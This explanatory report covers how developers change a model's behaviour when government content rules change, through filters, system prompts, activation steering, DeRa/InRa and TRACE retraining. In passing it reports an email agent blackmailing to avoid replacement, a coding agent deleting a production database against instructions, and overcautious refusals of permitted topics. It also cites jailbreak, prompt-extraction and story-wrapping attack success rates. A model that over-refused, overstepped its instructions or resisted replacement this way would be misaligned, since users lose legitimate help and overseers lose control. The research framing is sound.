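This can happen without any intent to cheat. The Standardization Administration of China suggests that developers keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. Neither that clause nor the instructions for building the assessment banks tells developers to keep training and test questions separate. If the same employees write both sets, the wording will probably be similar.

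Some test material is public. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, developers test models on hundreds of real Chinese exam papers collected from the internet. In one logic question, from a mock civil service exam more than twelve years old, test-takers must choose the reasoning that defeats an argument made by "Taiwan independence elements". A model might choose the right option because it has seen the exam or because it can follow the logic, so a correct answer wouldn't show what the model writes when a user asks an open question about Taiwan.

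Varying the questions makes the test harder. Rhodes and Singer test each rule with four versions of a request: a plain one, one inside a story, a borderline case and one made under pressure. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by 0.213 between the plain and pressured versions, while two Claude models did about equally well on both. GPT-4o followed only 28.0 percent of the rules in all four versions. Rhodes and Singer also propose rewording each rule to check whether a model has learned only one phrasing, but they have not yet run that test.

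### Restricting more than the law asks

In July 2024 the Financial Times reporters Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu described how Chinese officials tested models, in an article that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told them that its model failed the first time and that the reason "wasn't very clear". The company asked its peers, did some "guessing and adjusting", and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

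A company that doesn't know where the line is has good reason to stay well back from it. Let $p$ be the chance that the regulator objects to an answer, $V$ the cost to the company if it does, and $R$ the cost of refusing a question that was in fact allowed. Refusing is then the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{R}{R+V}$$

If a violation is 99 times as bad for a company as a needless refusal, the company should refuse whenever it sees more than a 1 percent chance of a violation. Under the medicines regulator's original ban on answers about doses, such a company might also block questions about storing insulin or giving worming tablets to a dog.

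China limits a model to 15 refusals in a sample of 300 questions it should answer. This discourages refusals, but a company can still block a whole subject if few test questions touch on it. According to Language Log, some companies reject every question about Xi Jinping. An American vendor unsure what "neutral" means could likewise have its model decline political questions, and Vought's memo sets no limit on refusals. Telling companies which answers failed and why would reduce the guessing, but it would also make it easier to train for the test.

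### Rules with and without reasons

Developers can also explain a rule to the model. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives reasons for most of its instructions and reserves fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes cases. The reasons are meant partly to keep the model from over-generalising from narrow rules, a risk the constitution describes.

If a user asks which cold remedies also contain paracetamol, a rule about stating doses doesn't strictly cover the question, but people do overdose by taking two products with the same ingredient. A model that has also learned the regulator's reason for the rule, which is to keep people away from worse sources, has some guidance on how to answer.

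There is little evidence yet on how much it helps to give a model the reasons behind a rule. Rhodes and Singer found that two Claude models broke the strictly worded obligations in Anthropic's constitution on 0 of 88 and 3 of 87 test prompts, while GPT-4o broke those in OpenAI's specification on 58 of 160. But that version of GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the specification. The constitution may also be easier to follow, since three models from Google and Meta, which had no part in either document, scored 8 to 12 points higher on it than on the specification. The strictly worded obligations, which use "must", are also the part of the constitution that most resembles a list of bare rules.

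Teaching a model the reasons for a rule also makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can see whether an answer contains the dose in the leaflet, but not whether the model weighed the rule's purpose sensibly. For a narrow duty like stating a dose, a plain rule with a good test probably covers most of what is needed. Reasons are more useful for a term like "neutral", where no list of examples will cover every case, but they give the developer more to rewrite when the government changes the rule. If a model has learned that refusing dose questions prevents overdoses, the developer has to replace that argument as well as the rule.

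## What can a developer change without retraining the model?

If the medicines regulator's ban on dose answers takes effect at midnight, the developer has no time to write preference pairs, train on them and test the result. It can still change what surrounds the model, such as the filters and the system prompt, or intervene in the model's calculations while they run. Nearly all of these methods leave the weights unchanged.

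### Keyword filters

A keyword filter compares text with a list, which for the ban would hold the names of common medicines. An employee can add an entry in minutes, and China's reference methods call for new keywords every week. Baracaldo classifies a list of forbidden words as "hard" enforcement, because the program treats the same text the same way every time. A provider can keep a separate list for each country and choose one by the user's account or network address, although a user who hides their location may get the wrong list.

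Filters of this kind are literal, so one that looks for "paracetamol" misses "para" and blocks a history essay that mentions the 500 mg tablets of the 1950s. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports similar errors from a test of 20 models on companies' English-language annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Ralph Lauren's filing with American regulators set off the filters of two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, because it mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Moonshot's filter also rejected six questions about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The test doesn't show whether these filters use word lists or something more elaborate. Refusals were rare overall, with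 18 left in the final data out of 23,736 attempts on Chinese companies' models.

Users could at least see that something had happened, because DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of a polite notice.

### Classifiers

A filter can also use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. Developers usually train one on thousands of labeled examples, so it can recognise a dose question that contains none of the listed words. The classifier infers the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. It is never given the rule itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. If the regulator replaces the ban with the leaflet rule, the developer has to label new examples and retrain the classifier, though this is usually a much smaller job than retraining the chatbot.

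A newer kind of classifier takes in a written policy along with the text to be checked each time it runs, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. If the developer replaces "block any answer that states a dose" with "block any answer that leaves out the leaflet's dose", the classifier applies the new rule to the next answer. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models of this kind for anyone to download. It had already been using a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose policies it can update faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

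This reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some launches. To save time and money, OpenAI first uses small trained classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects, and sends only those to the slower tool. Sometimes the check runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, so an answer could disappear after the user has started reading it.

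Policy-reading classifiers can also be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, OpenAI found. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger released model managed this for 46.3 percent of texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2 percent. This scoring is harsh, since a classifier that is right 87 percent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about half the time. But a company that has to follow several governments' rules has much the same need to get every verdict right.

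Under the leaflet rule, a classifier can detect that an answer lacks the dose, but the developer then needs another program to insert the leaflet's text or prompt the model again.

### System prompts

A developer can use the system prompt to forbid or require certain answers. If a government bans models from giving medicine doses, the developer can add "If the user asks about a dose, decline and suggest a pharmacist." If the government instead requires models to give the dose from the medicine's leaflet, the developer can replace that sentence with the new instruction and include the leaflet's text. The change applies the next time the model runs, and the developer can limit it to users in one country.

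Nothing forces a model to follow a developer's instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. OpenAI tested a milder case, in which the system message forbade a phrase and the user tried to trick the model into writing it. gpt-oss-120b avoided the phrase in about 91 percent of tests, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in about 79 percent. An instruction that contradicts the model's training is harder still to enforce, because the model may have been trained for a year to do the opposite.

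Most users never see the system prompt, though a persistent user can sometimes get the model to reveal it. When OpenAI tested whether users could extract the exact text, gpt-oss-120b did not reveal it about 83 percent of the time.

### Steering the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. In activation steering, the developer adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model is writing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the assumption behind many of these methods, that a single direction in this space of numbers controls a behaviour. Adding that direction should then increase the behaviour, and removing it should suppress it.

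García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, applied the idea to political refusals in Alibaba's Qwen models. In its simplest form, their method averages a layer's activations over prompts that the model refuses, does the same for prompts that it answers, and takes the difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the steering vector $v$. While the model writes, the method replaces the activations $h$ in several layers with

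$$h' = h + \alpha s v$$

where $s$ adjusts the size of the change to the layer and $\alpha$ is the strength that the developer chooses. A positive $\alpha$ makes refusals more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) also used one coefficient to weaken or strengthen censorship.

García-Ferrero and colleagues got their best results with a refined version of the vector, which gives less weight to directions in which the answered prompts already vary a lot. On 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics, it cut an 80-billion-parameter model's refusal rate, which included deflections and state-aligned answers, from 92 to 24 percent. The steered model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, but its score on engineering questions fell from 76.9 to 67.7 percent. Steering was much less selective in one small model with 4 billion parameters, whose refusal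 rate on the harmful requests fell from 99 to 55 percent.

Reversing the vector made the model refuse questions it had previously answered. The large model normally refused a quarter of the questions in a set about world politics. García-Ferrero and colleagues raised that to nearly half with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest increase in refusals of ordinary prompts. When they pushed the rate towards 100 percent, the model refused most ordinary prompts as well. A developer who steered a chatbot to refuse every question about doses might therefore find that it also refuses to give recipes.

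Preparing a vector takes some work. García-Ferrero and colleagues used more than a thousand prompts even for their smaller dataset. After that, the developer can change $\alpha$ immediately or set it differently for different users, who see only the answers and not the value of $\alpha$. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals but not accuracy, so their results don't show that the answers the model gave once it stopped refusing were true.

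### Adjusting the strength of alignment while the model runs

Preference training uses a penalty, a form of regularisation, to keep the model close to its starting point. A number, $\beta$, sets the penalty's strength. If $\beta$ is too large, the model hardly changes. If it is too small, the model may score higher on the reward but write worse text. Finding a good value normally requires training several models.

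Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a shortcut, which they call DeRa. They proved that the ideal models for different values of $\beta$ are all geometric mixtures of the original model and a single aligned one. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing $\beta$ by a number $\lambda$ raises this factor to the power $\lambda$. The developer doesn't need to know the reward, because the factor equals the aligned model's probability divided by the original model's, apart from the rescaling. This gives

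$$\pi^*(\beta/\lambda)(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\left[\dfrac{\pi^*(\beta)(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi^{\text{sft}}(y'\mid x)\left[\dfrac{\pi^*(\beta)(y'\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sft}}(y'\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. $\pi^{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives that answer ("sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers that comes before preference training). $\pi^*(\beta)(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model aligned with penalty $\beta$, and $\pi^*(\beta/\lambda)(y\mid x)$ is the probability for a model aligned with penalty $\beta/\lambda$, which the developer doesn't have to train. The sum runs over every possible answer $y'$. The developer chooses $\lambda$. A value of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the aligned model, and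 anything above 1 moves further from the original model than the aligned model does.

Suppose that a chatbot can answer the paracetamol question in only two ways. The original model states the dose with probability 0.8 and declines with probability 0.2. After alignment, each answer has probability 0.5. The ratio in square brackets is then 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for stating the dose and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for declining. With $\lambda = 2$, the two products are:

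- stating the dose: 0.8 × 0.625² = 0.3125
- declining: 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25

Dividing each by their sum, 1.5625, gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the chatbot now declines four times in five. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it would decline one time in three.

A real model has too many possible answers to add up, so DeRa works one token at a time. For each token, both models give every candidate a raw score. DeRa multiplies the aligned model's scores by $\lambda$ and the original model's by $1-\lambda$, adds them, and turns the result into probabilities. This is only an approximation, so Liu, Guo and colleagues compared it with models they had retrained at different strengths. When a Google model judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, the two approaches performed about equally well, even for $\lambda$ above 1.

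Running two models side by side doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. High values of $\lambda$ also damage the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a model gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and advised against it at 1, but at 10 its warning began to lose coherence. Changing $\lambda$ strengthens or weakens everything the model learned in preference training at once. Setting it to 0 might end the refusals of dose questions, but it could also bring back the credit card instructions. DeRa can make a model more or less cautious, but it can't teach the model the leaflet rule.

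*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) later introduced InRa, a method that does not need the second model. InRa copies the model's bottom layer, sets the copy so that it initially passes text through unchanged, and trains only that copy. At run time, the model processes the text both with and without this "layer adapter" and mixes the two sets of scores using $\lambda$. The adapter needs training only once. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training the adapter took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 35 minutes for the whole model. The two did about equally well (45.1 and 45.5 percent) on Arena-Hard, which tests whether a judge prefers a model's answers.

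The savings come with weaker performance. With $\lambda = 2$, InRa reached only 50.3 percent on the same test, compared with 58.0 percent for DeRa. InRa still has to store twice as many intermediate results as an ordinary model, which can slow it down. Its score for the second reply in a conversation also fell from 7.53 to 5.58 out of 10 as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only single exchanges. In principle, a developer could train an adapter on one country's rules and set $\lambda$ to 0 everywhere else, but their experiments covered general helpfulness and the length of a model's reasoning, not conflicting laws.

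### Urgent orders and downloaded models

These tools suit an urgent order because the developer can apply them quickly, limit them to the country concerned, and remove them if a court suspends the order or the regulator reconsiders. They also give the developer time to retrain the model. They may not satisfy every regulator, since China's reference methods test the model's raw output before any filter.

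Filters, steering and system prompts also work only when whoever runs the model uses them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of some models, and anyone who downloads those weights can run the model without the company's filters or steering and with a different system prompt. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude that censorship in the provider's systems affects only its own service, while censorship in the weights is present in every copy. A company can't recall those copies when the rule changes.

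When *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 through Moonshot's own interface, the model refused 20 of the questions about annual reports. It answered all 20 when they were sent to the same Moonshot systems through another company's proxy. The filter was evidently outside the weights, on the route to the model, so someone who tests only through a proxy could miss it.

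DeepSeek's R1 is restricted both by its training and, apparently, by software outside the model. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that the online chatbot sometimes deletes its own answers, which suggests that a separate program checks them after the model has started writing. But the same article describes a user whose local copy repeated official propaganda. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) documents the trained restrictions more thoroughly, using about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. It reports that the censorship persists when people run the model privately. For 97.3 percent of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and for the rest it openly refused. Because the study kept only prompts that triggered censorship,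 these figures show what form the censorship takes, not how often users encounter it.

In a test by Fortune (2025), a small version of R1 running on a laptop withheld less than the online R1, but the two have different weights, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from a filter. The small version answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs, and gave information about Xi Jinping that the online R1 had withheld. DeepSeek made these small versions by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

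Tests of the hosted service alone similarly can't always show whether training caused a suppressed answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent R1 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. DeepSeek's interface blocked four outright and returned a blank for eight. For another 72, the model's visible reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The 12 blocked or blank replies seem to come from a filter. An outsider can't tell whether the other 72 come from training or from some step between the reasoning and the answer.

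Researchers who have a model's weights can look for hidden behaviors more directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to reproduce the finished model's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but not to sensitive Chinese political topics. The procedure produced no such gap in Meta's Llama 2, so the gap in Qwen probably comes from its post-training.

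If China relaxed its rules tomorrow, DeepSeek could switch off its filter for everyone, but the stock answers would remain in R1's weights until somebody changed them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have already altered R1's behaviour without training it from scratch. The other tools differ mainly in how much preparation they need and in what a user can notice:

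| Tool | Speed of a change | Can the provider limit it to one country? | Reversibility | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Minutes | Yes, with a separate list | Delete the entry | Often an error or notice |
| Trained classifier | Slower, needs new examples and training | Yes, by switching it on for some users | Switch it off, or retrain it for a new rule | A blocked or deleted answer, but not the rule |
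| Policy-reading classifier | As fast as rewriting the policy | Yes, with a separate policy | Restore the old text | A blocked or deleted answer, but not the policy |
| System prompt | The next time the model runs | Yes, with a separate prompt | Restore the old text | Usually only the answer |
| Activation steering | Immediate once the vector exists | Yes, by setting the strength for each user | Set the strength to zero | Only the answer |
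| DeRa | Immediate if both models are available | Yes, by setting $\lambda$ for each user | Set $\lambda$ back to 1 | Only the answer, perhaps more slowly |
| InRa | Immediate after the adapter's training | In principle, by setting $\lambda$ for each user | Set $\lambda$ to 0 | Only the answer, perhaps more slowly |

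## How is a model retrained when a rule is reversed?

Filters, system prompts and steering leave the old behavior in the weights, so removing it takes more training. When the medicines regulator replaces its ban on dose answers with the leaflet rule, the obvious place to start is the data used to train the model to decline.

### Relabelling the old data

The developer still has the preference pairs from the year of the ban, and in many of them annotators marked a refusal as better than an answer that gave a dose. The straightforward method is to send every pair back to annotators with the new instructions. They choose the better answer again, or write a new one if neither is acceptable. The developer then repeats the preference training and tests the result.

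Labelling takes a lot of work. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preferences about safety, has more than 70,000 pairs. At two minutes a pair, relabelling them would take over 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A company can hire more people, but it then has to get them to interpret the rule the same way. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous guidelines, drifting interpretations and falling consistency among the problems of relabelling at scale.

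The cost of computing varies much more. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that repeating DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That is about eight years on one chip, or three days on a thousand. But that training teaches a model to reason at length. Preference training on a fixed set of pairs can need far less computing, and Sen Sharma and colleagues set up their code for three graphics cards and a single pass through the data. For one changed rule, labelling and testing may well cost more than the training itself.

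### Keeping what the regulator didn't change

A developer could save money by training only on pairs about doses. The risk is that this would also change the model's answers on other subjects. Chen and colleagues write the general objective of continual alignment, meaning alignment that developers repeat as preferences change, as

$$L_{\text{align}} = L^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t}) - \gamma M_{<t}$$

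Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$, to make this total small. $L^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}$ is large when the model's answers go against the preferences of the current round, $t$. $R$ measures how far the new model, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from the versions approved in earlier rounds, $\pi_{<t}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. $M_{<t}$ is an optional term that uses stored examples of earlier preferences, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts.

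When a rule is reversed, no single value of $\lambda$ is right, because a high value also protects the old refusals and a low one puts other good behaviour at risk. Chen and colleagues found no dedicated benchmark with conflicting norms, so methods are hard to compare on this problem.

### Sorting the old pairs

Sen Sharma and colleagues designed TRACE, short for Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation, to separate the old behaviour worth keeping from the behaviour that has to go, without new human labels. They presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The developer needs the original preference pairs, the new policy in writing, and a stronger model to act as judge. In their experiments the judge was GPT-4o. It checks both answers in every old pair against the new policy, and TRACE then does one of three things:

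- It inverts the pair if the old better answer now breaks the policy and the old worse answer complies.
- It suppresses both answers if both break the policy.
- It retains the pair if the old better answer still complies.

Swapping the two answers whenever the better one has become wrong is not enough, because the other answer may also be wrong. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this the "False Dichotomy Problem". A preference label records only that one answer was better than the other under the rule at the time. During the ban, annotators would have preferred a refusal to either a correct dose or a dangerous one, because the ban covered both. The leaflet rule makes the refusal wrong in both pairs, but swapping the answers would train the model to prefer the dangerous dose in one of them.

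Suppose the developer has 1,000 old pairs, and the judge sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Pairs | Example question | Old better answer | Old worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 600 | How do I reheat rice safely? | Correct advice | Careless advice |
| Invert | 250 | How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day? | A refusal | The leaflet's dose |
| Suppress | 150 | How much of the syrup can a four-year-old have? | A refusal | The dose for an adult |

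The new rule conflicts with 400 of the old labels. If the developer swapped all 400, the model would learn to prefer a wrong dose in 150 of those cases.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also retain pairs in which both answers comply, since the new policy gives no reason to prefer either. This matters if a government only lifts a ban. Suppose the regulator had allowed chatbots to state doses but not required them to. Refusals would still comply, so TRACE would retain all 250 pairs that it inverts under the leaflet rule, and the training would keep the model close to its old refusals. A developer who wanted the chatbot to state doses would have to write that preference into their own specification.

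### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and TRACE uses a different one for each group of pairs. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won under the old rule and $y_l$ the one that lost. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the old model. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the quantity

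$$\Delta(a,b)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

shows how far training has shifted the model from $b$ towards $a$. The loss for an inverted pair is

$$\ell_{\text{invert}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_l,y_w)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a shift. This is the usual loss of direct preference optimization with the two answers swapped.

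For the paracetamol pair, we use $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $\Delta = 0$, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training makes the dose answer about 148 times as likely as before and the refusal about 1/148 as likely, $\Delta$ is about $5 - (-5) = 10$, because the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5. Then $\beta\Delta = 1$, $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313.

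The model may still refuse after that shift, because $\Delta$ measures the change from the old model, which was trained for a year to favour refusals. If the old model was 163,000 times as likely to write this refusal as this dose answer, the retrained model would still be about seven times as likely to write the refusal. The developer therefore has to check the model's answers as well as the loss.

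For a suppressed pair, TRACE pushes both answers down:

$$\ell_{\text{suppress}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each half of the loss starts at 0.693 and shrinks as its answer becomes less likely. With the syrup question, the model learns to avoid both that refusal and the adult dose, but the loss doesn't train it to give the right dose. It could word the refusal differently or make up another number. TRACE therefore has an option in which a stronger model writes a corrected answer, $y_c$, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta(y_c,y_w))$. For medicines, the developer would do better to copy the dose from the leaflet.

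For retained pairs, TRACE penalises any change in the model's probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{retain}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Since the sum over all possible answers has too many terms to compute, TRACE compares the two models' predictions along the old better answer. The penalty protects the advice about rice, though probably not completely. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that a similar penalty only partly reduced unwanted changes when developers fine-tuned models for new tasks.

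### Deciding which conflicts matter most

Some conflicting pairs do more than others to move the model towards the new policy, so TRACE gives each one an impact weight. It relies on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. TRACE computes a gradient $g_i$ for each conflicting pair $i$, and a target gradient $g$ for a small batch of examples labelled under the new policy. The impact weight is

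$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\langle g,g_i\rangle)}{\sum_k \max(0,\langle g,g_k\rangle)}$$

The brackets stand for the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The sum in the denominator covers all the conflicting pairs. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, the target gradient is (2, 1), and three conflicting pairs have the gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are 3, 1 and −2. TRACE replaces the negative one with 0 and divides each by the total, so the pairs get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The last pair doesn't affect the update, even though its old label contradicts the new rule.

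The dot product is a shortcut, because in theory the calculation also needs the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter in the model. That table is too large to compute for a model with 8 billion parameters, so Sen Sharma and colleagues treat it as a single constant, which cancels out when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

The target batch is also rough. About a third of it is retained pairs and another third is inverted pairs. The rest is suppressed pairs, where TRACE fills in the missing good answer with a compliant answer picked at random from anywhere in the data. So the "better" answer to the syrup question could be the adult paracetamol dose from another pair, or the advice about rice.

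The complete objective is

$$L_{\text{TRACE}}=\sum_{i\in I\cup S} w_i\,\ell_i+\alpha\sum_{j\in R}\ell_{\text{retain},j}$$

where $I$, $S$ and $R$ are the inverted, suppressed and retained pairs, $\ell_i$ is the loss that belongs to pair $i$'s group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for changing retained behaviour. It has the same structure as the general objective of Chen and colleagues, except that it applies the pull towards the old model only where the old answer is still acceptable.

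If all 400 conflicting pairs in the dose example had equal weights, their part of the loss would start at 0.953. It would fall to 0.431 once each inverted pair had shifted by 10 and each suppressed answer's log-ratio had fallen to −10. The retained part of the loss would start at zero and could only rise, so training stops being worthwhile when further progress on doses raises the retained part too much.

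### How well TRACE worked

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose old policy covers 19 kinds of harm. Among other changes, the new policy ranks those harms, allows exceptions for purposes such as education or therapy, and requires answers to acknowledge uncertainty. Under the old policy, a Qwen model told a user with severe anxiety that it couldn't help with mental health and suggested a professional. After retraining with TRACE, the model also offered breathing exercises and other first steps.

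The main measure was policy agreement, the share of answers that the judge found compliant with the new policy. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.7 percent with TRACE, compared with 52.2 percent for a simpler baseline that used the judge but not TRACE's sorting and weighting. TRACE also needed less data, reaching 55.9 percent with only 5,000 pairs. Results for Google's Gemma-2-9B with the full 20,000 pairs were similar, at 71.8 percent for TRACE and 53.9 percent for the baseline.

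Nearly three in ten of the Llama model's answers still broke the new policy. The model would fall well short of a 90 percent pass mark like the one China's standard sets for its own list of risks. GPT-4o did both the sorting and the scoring, so if it misread the policy, the Llama model could learn the same error and still score well.

Removing parts of the method showed what each one contributed. MMLU, in the last column, is a general knowledge test.

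| Version of TRACE, on Llama-3.1-8B | Policy agreement (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| Without sorting (suppresses every pair) | 58.1 | 70.2 |
| Without impact weights | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| Without the penalty for retained pairs | 71.5 | 64.1 |

Sorting affected policy agreement the most. The penalty for retained pairs slightly reduced agreement, but without it the model's general knowledge score fell by six points. Even the complete version scored about three points lower than the original model on a test of common sense.

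Full relabelling still did better than TRACE. In another comparison, it reached 73.8 percent policy agreement, compared with 70.2 percent for TRACE and 55.8 percent for U2A, an earlier method that only suppresses unwanted answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, human annotators preferred the fully relabelled model to TRACE in 68.2 percent of cases. TRACE was also easier to get around. Testers who hid a forbidden request inside a story succeeded 27.3 percent of the time against TRACE and 11.3 percent against full relabelling.

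However, GPT-4o also did this "full relabelling", so the comparison doesn't account for how inconsistent human annotators are. To imitate a less reliable judge, Sen Sharma and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the labels. Full relabelling fell to 62.4 percent and TRACE to 61.5 percent, which nearly closed the gap. A company with tired or confused annotators might lose little by choosing TRACE.

Annotators preferred TRACE's answer to U2A's in 81.8 percent of comparisons. The project's web page wrongly describes this figure as the share of the gap between U2A and full relabelling that TRACE closes. A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much, so the share has to be calculated from the policy agreement scores. These are 55.8 for U2A, 70.2 for TRACE and 73.8 for full relabelling, which means TRACE closes 80 percent of the gap. Even with full relabelling, the model breaks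 the policy in about a quarter of its answers.

A second test used artificial data so that the correct label for each pair was known in advance. GPT-4o wrote answers under an old policy with four rules. The new policy kept two of them and reversed the rule on personal attacks, so a model that had avoided all insults now had to give blunt, even confrontational criticism on request. It tightened the fourth rule, a ban on specific medical advice, by adding alternative medicine. TRACE averaged 70.2 percent across the three models. Neither test included a duty like the leaflet rule, under which a single wrong number makes the whole answer wrong.

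### Writing new examples from the new rule

A developer can generate new pairs directly from the specification instead of reusing old ones, as *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. One language model plans how to provoke a violation, another writes the question, and a third tries to answer it within the rules. If a judge finds that the answer breaks a rule, it becomes the worse answer in a new pair. The model that the developer wants to train then writes the better answer with the rules in its prompt. For the leaflet rule, the developer could use the old model's refusals as worse answers.

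Training a model to follow a different set of rules can take only a few hundred examples. Wang and colleagues built ten specifications, each with 8 to 13 rules selected from OpenAI's published specification, and needed between 277 and 720 training pairs for each. Average compliance rose from 0.83 to 0.92 for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, they didn't train a model on one rule and then on its opposite.

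The largest model in this recent work has 27 billion parameters. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, a Qwen model wrote its own training tasks from a specification and graded its own answers. The tasks come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. Under the leaflet rule, one question might be about a three-year-old and an otherwise identical one about a thirteen-year-old, so the model has to use the age and can't simply learn to give a number.

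In reinforcement learning, the model scores each answer once against criteria written for that task and once against the whole specification, then multiplies the two scores. Both scores were needed. With the specification score alone, the model became slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests, as its harm score on the AgentHarm test rose from 22.6 to 26.7. With both, the harm score fell to 14.9. Training on the model's best answers, without reinforcement learning, did about as well (14.8). In simulations where an email agent faced replacement, this second method cut the rate of blackmail and other unethical actions from 79.1 to 3.8 percent.

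SIGMA made the model safer in ways that its earlier training presumably also favoured. Reversing a rule would be harder with a method in which the model grades itself, because a model that has learned to treat answers about doses as violations might mark them down even when the new rule makes them correct.

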